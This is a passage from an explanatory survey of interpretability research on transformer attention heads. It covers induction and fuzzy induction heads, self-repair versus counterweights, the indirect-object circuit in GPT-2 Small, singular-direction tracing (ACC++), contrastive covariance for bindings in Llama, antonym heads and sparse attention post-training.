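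The formula works only if the information passes through one head on its way from source to target. In the earlier graphs, the two features could be many layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can pass through any of 12 heads or skip them all at each layer, which gives 13⁵ = 371,293 routes. Routes that stop at intermediate words add to this total. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features, so adding up each head's share soon becomes impractical.

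Kamath and colleagues get around this by checkpointing. They describe the model in terms of features at every layer, so that any link between neighbouring descriptions passes through at most one attention layer. Several heads in that layer may still share a link, but chains of heads are cut into single steps. The researchers tried three ways of doing this:

- Multi-token transcoders imitate a layer while moving information between positions. In the version described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its research, each feature has its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.
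- Sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer add features at the point where the heads write. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had trained these on models with up to 2 billion parameters, and found induction features among others.
- Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream itself describe everything present at each layer.

They chose the third, which built up the least error.

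### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues used these tools to check both halves of the two-head account in a large commercial model. They first looked at how information about "Aunt" reached "Sally". Most of the many links between the two words connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. Nearly all the strong links ran through the same group of heads, which acted as previous-token heads. But these heads' attention scores came mostly from a "first name" feature on the query side and a feature for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. On this prompt, the heads responded to what the words were, and perhaps also to their being adjacent. The analysis left out position, so it can't show how much each contributed.

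The second half also differed somewhat from the textbook version. A small set of heads carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their scores were higher for any name, and higher still for the names of aunts and uncles. A classic induction head would match the token "Aunt" with "preceded by the token Aunt", but these heads matched on a broader category, which "Sally" belonged to because of the word before it. Such a head would probably also attend to "Bob" in a text about Uncle Bob, at least when no aunt was available.

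To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues selected heads with high loadings between the two words and scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the QK circuits of those heads read them. When they removed the features, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. This is good evidence that the features determine where the heads attend. The rest of the model still had the original description of "Sally" and still predicted a name of the right kind, but it had lost the link to the particular name in the text.

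However, the researchers had to steer about 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. In a model with 1,000 heads, that would be 30 to 100, far more than the pair in the classic account. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, the number they had to steer fell by more than half, which suggests that those other heads had been compensating. The researchers left a closer study of this to later work.

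### Do heads really take over from one another?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this kind of compensation after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from a different prompt. In one example, when they did this to layer 18, the attention layer at layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer. The contributions of most other attention layers barely changed. Some late MLPs, which normally suppress the leading answer, also suppressed it less.

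The finding was surprising because the researchers had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would give it an obvious reason to develop backups. The compensation was incomplete, and on average the model still lost some confidence in its answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare a head's direct effect with how much the score of the correct token falls when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The direct effect is what the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up about 0.3, which they call self-repair. The score can also fall by more than the direct effect, because later components fail without the head's output.

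Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the missing 0.3 often comes from components that were already offsetting the head's effect, which they call counterweights. Suppose that a later component normally subtracts 0.3 whenever the head adds 0.5. When the experimenter removes the head's signal, the component stops subtracting. The score falls by 0.2, as in Rushing and Nanda's example, even though no backup has switched on.

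A single ablation can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because it only compares the signal at full strength with the signal gone. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four models from different developers whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for a little over half of the verdict. They set these neurons to different doses, λ, between their normal value (λ = 1) and the value they would have for a statement of the opposite kind (λ = −1). At λ = 0 the signal carried no information about truth. They then measured the contribution E of other components at each dose and fitted a straight line:

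E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. A counterweight has a negative slope, so its contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens. The contribution of a backup that switched on below some signal level would stay flat until the signal fell to that level, then rise. Of the 81 components that the chosen neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted most of the variation at doses left out of the fit. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of choosing between two names, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

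This seriously challenges the idea that models repair themselves, but Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words about truth or falsehood, so the high share of counterweights may not be typical. They also claim a linear relationship only within the range of normal activations, and they did not study induction.

Their account also does not easily explain everything that Kamath and colleagues saw. A counterweight that keeps attending to the same words and merely writes less would behave the same way whether or not the experimenter froze its attention pattern. Yet freezing the patterns more than halved the number of heads that Kamath and colleagues had to steer. So part of the compensation in induction probably comes from heads changing where they attend. Those changes might still be proportional to the missing signal, as they would be in a counterweight. Researchers could test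 this by reducing the "name of aunt/uncle" features in small steps and plotting the attention of the unsteered heads at each step.

The answer may also depend on how induction heads relate to one another in a normal run. Models usually have several, and according to *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, relatively little is understood about their diversity and how they emerge in training.

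### HeadVis and the rhyming head

While the Aunt Sally analysis began with a prompt and worked back to the heads, HeadVis, a viewer that Luger and colleagues built, starts with a head and shows what it does across a large body of text. The viewer first plots all of a model's heads on a chart, and the researcher chooses the measurements for the axes. One of these is the induction score, a head's average attention weight on the correct position in literal repetitions. Heads at the extremes of the chart are often good ones to examine. For each head, the viewer shows passages where the head attends strongly, and a researcher can hover over a word to see where the head attends from that word. They can also select a pair of words and calculate the QK attribution for that pair, as well as an OV attribution, which similarly splits the head's output into pairs of features.

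Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely, which researchers call fuzzy induction. Some matched words across languages, and others matched opposites, the first items of two different lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score underrates these heads because it counts only exact repetitions of a token.

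One of the fuzzy heads responded to rhyme. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later line ending in "gleam", it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so this could not be literal induction. QK attribution showed that a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head matched sounds, whereas a literal induction head would have matched the word itself, pairing "the current token is dream" with "the token after dream".

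Only the head's QK circuit is fuzzy. Its OV circuit turned a feature for a line break into a feature that makes the model produce one, as a literal copying head's would. So the head makes a line break more likely once the rhyme has arrived, because the earlier line broke after the same sound, but it doesn't choose the rhyming word.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues predicted something like this, suggesting that heads in large models might complete the pattern [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only resembles A and B\* only resembles B. They gave examples from translation but could not demonstrate the mechanism. The rhyming head fits half of this pattern, since it matches A\* to A loosely but copies B exactly. Translation also needs a loose match between B\* and B, because the model has to find a word in one language and produce its equivalent in another.

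Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, report heads that seem to do this. Their concept-level induction heads attend to the ends of words that span several tokens and copy each word as a unit, while other heads copy one token at a time. They found that the concept-level heads are responsible for word-by-word translation, which fits the idea that these heads copy a meaning that later layers can express in either language. If so, the heads would be loose in what they copy as well as in what they match. This finding from a separate group is useful support, but a head that translates and a head that rhymes may have little in common beyond attending to what followed an earlier match.

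### Position and error

Kamath and colleagues did not include position in their account of induction, although it probably matters. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and then Aunt Carol, both names match the next "Aunt", and the features described so far don't favor either one. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model should attend to the most recent. Extending the method to include position in a model with rotary encoding would require calculating the interaction strength of each pair of features separately for each distance.

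Induction heads may not always select the most recent match, either. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) studied an open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on text in which the same token had several earlier continuations. The model's induction heads differed in how they selected among these continuations, and the selection depended on the context. A complete account of induction would have to explain these differences and the competition between positions, as well as the match that all the candidates share.

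The error terms are a more general problem. The expansion of the score is exact only because it includes e_q and e_k, the parts of the stream that the autoencoder missed. If a score is 8 and the recognisable pairs add up to 5, the other 3 come from terms that nobody can interpret, and these may have put "Sally" ahead of another name. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw, an error can influence later features but has no inputs of its own, so the graph can't show what caused it. Even recognisable features are uncertain, because Ameisen and colleagues found their labels typically much too coarse to describe exactly when a feature is active. The feature labelled "Name of aunt/uncle" might also be active for other relatives, or only for relatives in certain kinds of story, and a researcher would have to test it on many more prompts to find out.

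## Which directions tell a head where to look: names in GPT-2 and bindings in larger models

QK attribution, which Anthropic introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread, works only as well as the sparse autoencoder it uses. Other researchers look for attention directions without an autoencoder, either in a head's weights or in its query and key vectors. They have tested these methods mainly on sentences about who gave what to whom and on lists of which object is in which box.

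### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject. They often study it in GPT-2 Small, an open model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They measure success by the logit difference, the model's final score for "Mary" minus its final score for "John".

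Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) worked out the circuit that later studies use as a reference. It has three main stages:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. They write this into the stream there, together with a "positional signal" that points to the first "John".
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from the final word, "to", to the second "John" and copy this information to "to".
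3. Name-mover heads attend from "to" to a name and make the model more likely to produce it. The information from the S-inhibition heads is now part of their query and lowers their score for "John", so most of their attention goes to "Mary".

This circuit is a good place to look for attention directions, because the S-inhibition heads affect the answer by changing where other heads attend. Wang and colleagues did not establish what the positional signal consisted of, and called this one of the most interesting questions for later work. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero. Head 8.6 is an S-inhibition head, and head 9.9 is a name mover.

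### Splitting W_QK into directions

Suppose someone wants to know which earlier heads caused 9.9 to attend to "Mary". Looking for heads that wrote something 9.9 can read doesn't narrow the search much, because most earlier heads write at least a little into the part of the stream that any later head reads. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by splitting W_QK with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition:

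W_QK = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The u_i are query-side directions at right angles to one another, the v_i are key-side directions at right angles to one another, and σ_i is the strength of each pair. A head of dimension 64 has at most 64 pairs. The score splits in the same way:

score(q, k) = Σ_i σ_i (u_i · x_q)(v_i · x_k)

For a given pair of tokens, a few of these terms are usually large and positive, and the rest, some positive and some negative, roughly cancel. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. If the terms were 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the score would be 14. They would discard the last four, which add up to −1, and keep the 9 and 6, which add up to 15, close to the true score.

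They applied this rule to 256 prompts, wherever a head put more than half its weight on one token other than the first. Typically 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. Ordinary passages unrelated to the task gave similar results. The remaining terms were not necessarily those with the largest σ_i, so W_QK itself need not have a low rank. The score needs few terms because the text lines up with only a few of the head's directions at a time.

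Larger models may be similar. In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) examined five models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters and found that 2 to 11 components accounted for 90% of the variance in each head's attention scores. Lee extracted these components from the scores rather than from W_QK, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

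The number of directions each head used also fits what the head does. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on a single pair of directions. Head 8.6 consistently used about six. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, used a broad set, as expected, since it has to recognise when any two tokens are identical. When these heads were not attending strongly, the largest terms came from completely different pairs.

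Franco and Crovella suggest why singular directions might correspond to something meaningful, though nothing guarantees that they do. The outer product of two vectors gives that pair a higher score than any other rank-one matrix of the same norm. A head that learns to attend from one kind of token to another could therefore develop a pair of singular directions that align with the vectors representing those two kinds. This works neatly only if the features the head responds to are nearly at right angles to one another, since singular directions always are. Otherwise, one feature will be spread over several singular directions.

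### Tracing from head to head

Franco and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head had written along the selected directions. They kept the smallest set of heads that supplied 70% of the total, then repeated the procedure from any of those heads that were themselves attending strongly. When they used all 64 directions of head 9.9, a great many heads seemed to contribute to its query, but with only the selected directions, heads 8.6, 7.3 and 7.9 stood out. All three were S-inhibition heads in the reference circuit.

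To test a link between two heads, they subtracted what the earlier head had written along the later head's chosen directions, or added it a second time. Subtraction nearly always reduced the logit difference, and addition raised it. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after an edit, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was generally above 0.999, and the stream's length typically changed by less than 1%. Because the edits were so small, the result is easier to trust than one from removing a whole head.

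Agreement with the reference circuit was only moderate. After Franco and Crovella reduced their trace to its most frequent links, 52% of its heads belonged to the reference circuit, and the trace included 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the extra heads may be real discoveries. Head 2.8, for instance, attends to the verb "gave" and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6. Others may be noise, since the researchers thought their rule for discarding terms might be too permissive. They also left out the MLPs.

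### Attention-causal communication

The 2024 method had a rule for choosing directions but no definition of its goal. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) defines the goal as solving the attention-causal communication problem. When a head attends from one token to another, the problem is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there without what those components wrote into that subspace. A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations. The paper calls what the components write into it a signal.

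Whether a head "would have attended" depends on softmax, which does not divide into shares, so Franco and Crovella replaced it with a measure they call relative attention:

relative attention(q, k) = score(q, k) − the average of score(q, j) over the other available positions j

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the relative attention of the first position is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The measure is positive when a position receives more than an equal share of the attention. Because it is linear, each singular direction and each earlier component contributes a specific amount to it, and the researchers can add up the largest contributions until they account for the total.

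Their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, also applies the method to attention sinks and traces them to particular signals. These are on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google. Heads therefore don't seem to attend to a sink merely because nothing else matched.

Relative attention is a rough stand-in for softmax because it averages the other positions' scores. Scores of 4, −2 and −2 give the first position a relative attention of 6, and so do scores of 4, 4 and −8. But the first position's softmax weight is above 0.99 with the first set of scores and only 0.5 with the second, where another position also scores 4.

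### What ACC++ adds

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used the softmax weights themselves instead of the stand-in. In their method, ACC++, each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the earlier components are 108 heads, 9 MLPs and the token embedding. With 64 singular directions, that gives 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates on each side.

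ACC++ ranks the candidates with a technique called integrated gradients. It scales all the scores up from zero to their true values and adds up each candidate's effect on the attention weight along the way:

importance of i = ∫₀¹ p_k(t) [c_ik − Σ_j c_ij p_j(t)] dt

Here c_ij is what candidate i adds to the score of position j, and p_j(t) is the weight on position j when the scores are scaled to a fraction t of their true values. The bracket compares what the candidate adds at the attended position k with the weighted average of what it adds across all positions. A candidate that raises every score equally has zero importance, as it should, because such a change doesn't affect the softmax output.

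The method then removes candidates, the most important first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For the names task, the threshold was 2.5 times an equal share of attention, or 0.125 with 20 available tokens. On the key side, the method removes each candidate from all positions at once, because the positions compete for attention. The removed candidates are the signals, and repeating the procedure for the heads that wrote them produces a graph for the whole prompt.

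With rotary position encoding, each distance between query and key would need its own decomposition. Franco and colleagues avoid this by applying an equivalent transformation to the stream vectors before they reach W_QK, so each head has a single set of singular directions.

The resulting graphs are much smaller. For the names task in Gemma-2 2B, the average graph shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 links to 87 nodes and 215 links. In GPT-2 Small, it shrank from 205 nodes and 639 links to 85 nodes and 154 links. The new graphs matched the reference circuits about as well as the old ones. Most signals used a single direction, and removing the signals changed the model's performance far more than removing random ones did. The search stops as soon as the attention falls below the threshold and does not try every combination, so it may not find the smallest possible set.

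A small graph is only useful if someone can tell what its signals mean. A language model described each signal from the 40 passages where it was strongest. A second language model then used the description to try to pick out 20 of these passages from a mix that included 20 random ones. The descriptions passed a statistical test, which required only that they beat chance, for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in the similarly small Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.76 in an earlier study of sparse-autoencoder features. In Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three, ACC++ can usually identify the direction that moved a head's attention, but nobody can yet describe what most of these directions mean.

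### Before or after "and"

Kissane and colleagues identified the unexplained positional signal by using sparse autoencoders for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small to compare two versions of the task. In the sentence about the store, the recipient comes first ("Mary and John"), an order researchers call ABBA. If the sentence begins with "John and Mary" instead, the order is BABA.

At the second "John", the researchers set each layer 5 feature to zero, one at a time. Hundreds of features were active at that position at least once in 100 prompts, but zeroing only three of them lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average. All three responded to repeated names and depended on the word "and". Two were active when the name's first mention came before "and", as in BABA, and the third when it came after, as in ABBA, so the positional signal recorded which side of "and" the first mention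 was on.

All three features came mainly from the same induction head, 5.5, which attends the same way in both versions. Anyone who studied only its attention pattern would have concluded it was performing ordinary induction and missed the difference.

Kissane and colleagues also checked the finding without relying on the autoencoder. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from two kinds of altered prompt. The first kind had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where removing the outputs counts as 0% and leaving them alone as 100%. The second kind changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept about 43%. This is strong evidence that the signal depends on "and" and hardly at all on where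 the names stand in the text.

The features also showed how the signal reaches head 9.9. Kissane and colleagues multiplied out the part of that head's score that comes from layer 5 through head 8.6. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in this part over 100 prompts, while terms involving the autoencoders' errors explained about 15%. In BABA prompts, "repeated name that came before 'and'" on the query side interacted positively with "name after 'and'" on the key side, which raised the score for Mary. In ABBA prompts, "repeated name that came after 'and'" interacted negatively with the same key-side features, which lowered the score for John. So an "S-inhibition" head can promote the recipient as well as inhibit the subject.

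The autoencoders were not accurate enough to trace the whole circuit. Kissane and colleagues replaced the real attention outputs with the reconstructed ones, which worked well in layers 1 to 6 but lowered the logit difference in layers 0, 7 and 8. In the last layers the replacement raised the logit difference, though other changes in the predictions suggested that the reconstructions were damaging the model there too.

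Franco and colleagues reached a similar account of the BABA prompts without using an autoencoder. They compared the ACC++ graphs of many prompts, and those from GPT-2 Small separated cleanly into two groups, ABBA and BABA. The signals that reached the query side of head 9.9 had negative cosine similarity between the groups. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" that a language model had labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote the same feature at "to", and 9.9 attended from "to" to "Kelly" because the features matched. For ABBA prompts, the labels were vaguer and referred to repeated or parallel structure.

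The agreement on BABA prompts is reassuring because singular directions and sparse autoencoders have different weaknesses. But the two descriptions differ in breadth. The passages that most strongly activated the signal from head 8.6 include computer code in which "a2" follows "a1" and a sentence about the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2. In these passages, an item can be the second of a pair without an "and". Perhaps the model detects "and" in layer 5 and combines it with other signs of a pair by layer 8. Running ACC++ on the "alongside" prompts would show whether head 9.9 still receives the same signal.

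The account may be peculiar to GPT-2 Small. Graphs from Pythia-160M grouped mainly by wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". In mGPT, a multilingual model, the graphs grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Heads used for several languages often received different signals in each. These differences increased with the languages' distance in syntax (correlation 0.83) and ancestry (0.88). But the researchers tested only English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, which make six pairs, and they call the result suggestive.

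### Contrastive covariance

ACC++ finds a direction first and looks for its meaning afterwards. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property that a person has named and ask which directions carry it. They work with the head's short query and key vectors, y_q = W_Q x_q and y_k = W_K x_k. First they collect many pairs of these vectors in which the query and key match in the property, and many in which they do not, while keeping everything else the same as far as possible. Then they calculate

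C⁺ = the average of y_q y_kᵀ over matching pairs

C⁻ = the average of y_q y_kᵀ over mismatched pairs

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Each average is a square table with a row for every number in the query vector and a column for every number in the key vector. It records which query and key numbers tend to be large together.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, each of them 1 or −1, and the first one represents the property. In matching pairs the first numbers agree, so their average product is 1. In mismatched pairs they disagree, and it is −1. Suppose the second numbers tend to agree for some other reason, with an average product of 0.5 in both sets. If the remaining products average zero, then

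C⁺ = [1, 0; 0, 0.5], C⁻ = [−1, 0; 0, 0.5], ΔC = [2, 0; 0, 0]

The semicolons separate the rows. The subtraction removes the second number's contribution, and what remains has rank 1 and points along the first number.

With real vectors, a singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the query-side and key-side directions that carry the property. Lee and colleagues estimate the property's rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to 99% of the total. Franco and Crovella apply the same decomposition to a head's weights rather than to a difference between two sets of data.

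### A head for which the answer is known

To test the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on an artificial task with a known answer. Each head received 16 items, each with a label and two hidden properties, and a query that matched one item on both properties. The head had to attend to that item and report its label. The researchers set the dimension of each property between 2 and 12 and the dimension of the heads to 8 or 16.

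The method recovered the correct ranks as long as the two properties together fitted into the head. It also recovered the properties' structure. A property made of three numbers, each 1 or −1, has eight possible values, and when the researchers plotted the recovered directions, these values appeared as the eight corners of a cube. The queries and keys for each value fell on the same corner. To test causality, the researchers swapped two items' coordinates in the recovered subspaces for both properties. This moved all the attention from the correct item to the other one, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

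The method failed when the properties had more dimensions than the head. The head then represented both properties in overlapping directions, a form of superposition, and the estimated ranks were wrong. How often this happens in the heads of real language models is an open question.

Another difficulty was that the heads with enough room treated the separate numbers in each property as independent features, although the researchers had defined the property as a single unit. The method found the subspace correctly, but the researchers set its boundary when they designed the comparison.

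### Categories and bindings in Llama

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Some of its heads act as filters. When a prompt lists mixed items and then names a category such as fruit, these heads attend to the fruits. The researchers wrote 2,000 such prompts and chose the three heads that most strongly preferred items in the requested category. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), ΔC had rank 1, so one direction on the query side and one on the key side were enough to represent the category. The researchers took one item from the requested category and one from another, and swapped their key vectors' coordinates in the space spanned by the five key directions. Much of the attention moved with the coordinates, but some stayed, which suggests that the heads were also using properties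 the method had not captured.

Binding is the problem of keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. For example, a prompt might list several pairs, starting with "the hat is in box O" and "the jam is in box Z", and end with a question about which box the jam is in. Earlier work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models solve this in more than one way. In the lexical mechanism, the model retrieves the box paired with the word "jam". In the order mechanism, it retrieves the second box, because the jam was the second object.

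The two mechanisms normally lead to the same box, so Lee and colleagues needed comparisons to separate them. For the order mechanism, they asked about the same object in every prompt but shuffled the list, then compared the box in the matching place with the other boxes. For the lexical mechanism, they kept the order but replaced the jam with a different object in a copy of each prompt, then compared the key vectors of the jam's original box in the two versions. They used 3,000 prompts with nine objects each, and studied the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time (chance is 11%).

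| Property | Dimensions it used | Effect of swapping two keys' coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| One semantic category | 1 | Much of the attention moved, using the five category directions together |
| Order in the list | usually 2 or 3 | Some of the attention moved |
| Identity of the object | usually 9 or 10 | Some of the attention moved |
| Order and identity together | both subspaces | Most of the attention moved |

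Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The tests of order also used objects that had not appeared when the researchers calculated ΔC, so the directions they found cannot be specific to one word.

Nine places in a list share two or three dimensions, so the model does not give each place a direction at right angles to the others. The number of dimensions did not appear to depend on how many objects the researchers included. Describing the order of a list with separate features, each a single direction, would break that order into pieces that mean little alone.

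*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes binding similarly. In its account, the query contains a pointer, the key contains an address, and heads in the later layers match the two to retrieve the answer, or payload. The evidence that the heads do this is a measurement of how strongly their matrices read from the relevant subspaces. This is weaker evidence than a swap that moves the attention, but it suggests that this kind of matching is not limited to lists of boxes.

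### How much of the score is left over

Because the score is linear in the query vector, Lee and colleagues could also divide it up. They took out the part of the query vector in the order subspace, then the part of what remained in the lexical subspace, and were left with a remainder:

score = order part + lexical part + remainder

If the two subspaces overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever part comes out first. The researchers began with order because it had fewer dimensions.

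In their published example, the head relied more on the object's identity than on its place in the list, though this may be partly because the lexical subspace is larger. The order part also gave some support to one wrong box, and the lexical part to another. Both mistakes might have gone unnoticed after softmax. The researchers could not explain a substantial remainder, which resembles the error terms in QK attribution.

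### What each method needs in advance

Contrastive covariance requires no training, but someone has to specify the property and construct the comparisons. It could have confirmed the role of "and" in GPT-2 Small, but only after someone thought to compare names before and after "and". Kissane and colleagues didn't need to suspect anything about "and", because the feature was already in their dictionary. But they had to train the dictionary first, and whatever it failed to capture was left in the error term.

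ACC++ uses the head's weights and a single run of the model, and needs neither a dictionary nor a named property. The researcher must still choose where the trace starts. In the names task, it started from the components that directly favoured the right name over the wrong one. Choosing them requires knowing the task and what counts as a correct answer. A starting point is harder to choose for open-ended text, where many continuations would be acceptable.

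The two methods also divide a head's computation into units of different sizes. ACC++ analyzes one singular direction at a time, so it could split a match on an object's identity, which took nine or ten dimensions in Llama, into several signals with separate labels. This finer division is an advantage if a head uses different singular directions for unrelated purposes. Contrastive covariance keeps the nine or ten dimensions together, but only because a person decided that they belonged to one property. The artificial heads, whose properties are known exactly, would allow a fair comparison of the two methods.

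Lee and colleagues would like to find such subspaces without naming the property first, but they expect the results to be hard to label because two components of a head may both make it attend to the same token. In the list of boxes, order and identity both lead to box Z, so nobody could tell them apart from where the head attends. Lee and colleagues could separate them only because they already knew about both mechanisms and had designed prompts that varied each one separately.

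## Finding an opposite, in an ordinary model and in one retrained for sparse attention

In induction and the names task, the right answer is already in the prompt, and a head only has to copy it. To complete "The opposite of 'small' is", a model has to find "small" and write its opposite. Researchers have traced this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku as Anthropic trained it, and in a version of GPT-2 that another group trained further so that its heads attend to very little.

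### From "petit" to "grand"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand". Anthropic's first graph of this prompt linked features for smallness to features for largeness, but did not show what turned one into the other. The researchers guessed that the model had "opposite heads", which invert the meaning of what they copy. They could not confirm this or explain why such heads would act on this prompt and not on others.

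Kamath and colleagues revisited the prompt using head loadings and QK attribution, and found that a limited group of heads carried the links. These heads' high loadings mean that their OV circuits do turn "small" into "large", as the researchers had guessed. Their attention scores came partly from query-side features for the idea of an opposite and key-side features for adjectives.

When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Inhibiting the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. If the intervention had simply damaged the model, it would probably have produced unrelated words. Instead, the model still represented smallness at the end of the prompt and had lost only the inversion. Presumably other heads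 carry the meaning of "petit" there unchanged.

An opposite head does the inverting in its OV circuit, whereas the fuzzy induction heads that match opposites use the opposite to find a position and then copy what is there.

A researcher can also look for such heads in the weights alone. A 2024 forum post, *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models*, did this with 54 pairs of opposites. The test passed each word's vector through a head's W_OV and the model's final matrix, then checked which of the 108 words scored highest. The best head in Pythia-1B, an open model, gave the listed opposite a little over 60% of the time, and some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud". The post reports antonym heads, judged by eye, in 11 of 13 open models with up to 3 billion parameters.

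In these heads, the largest eigenvalues of W_OV tended to be negative. An eigenvalue of −1 reverses a vector along the corresponding direction without changing its length. If "hot" were one unit of warmth plus one unit of "word about temperature", a head that reversed the first part and kept the second would produce "cold". Attempts to confirm this idea by manipulating the reversed directions were inconclusive. Ablation gave mixed support, since removing the top head did the most damage to the task in only two of the four models with the highest-scoring antonym heads. The OV weights also can't explain when a head attends to an adjective, and the French case adds that explanation.

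### Training a model to attend less

Even with good tools, the list of heads behind one answer can be long. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, argue that the list is long because ordinary training gives a model no incentive to use a simple algorithm. They train a finished model further with a penalty on attention edges, each of which links one query position to one key position in one head.

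Softmax never removes an edge completely, so Draye and colleagues add a gate, g, to each one:

g(q, k) = 1 with probability σ(score(q, k)), and 0 otherwise

output(q) = Σ_k g(q, k) A(q, k) W_OV x_k

Here σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any score into a probability. A score of 2 opens the gate 88% of the time, and a score of −4 opens it about 2% of the time. Suppose a head's softmax weights on three positions are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and only the first gate is open. The head then copies 0.67 times the first value vector and nothing from the others. If all three gates are closed, it copies nothing. Because the head can copy nothing this way, it no longer needs an attention sink. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the start of the text fell to about zero from layer 5 onward.

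The gates also make softmax attention somewhat easier to explain. A gate depends only on its own score, so a researcher can explain why an edge is open by looking at one pair of positions. The weight on an open edge still depends on the scores of other positions, because softmax includes even those whose gates are closed.

The expected number of open edges is the sum of the gate probabilities. Training tries to

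minimise Σ (expected open edges in each layer), subject to L ≤ τ

where L is the model's loss in predicting the next token and τ is a limit that the researchers set close to the original model's loss. In practice they minimise the number of edges plus λ(L − τ), and keep adjusting λ. When the loss is above the limit, λ rises and training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below it, λ falls and training closes more gates. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

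### What the retraining costs

Draye and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model whose original training data are public. They updated all of GPT-2's weights but trained only low-rank additions to OLMo's.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training passages | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss (τ) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
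| Edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the limit. The paper's abstract describes this as retaining the original loss, which is a slight overstatement. A rise of 0.02 in loss means the model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on average, and a rise of 0.04 means about 4% less. These drops are still small given how few edges remain. On a passage of 64 tokens, 0.22% comes to fewer than ten edges per head, whereas a rule that kept only the best edge for each token would keep 64.

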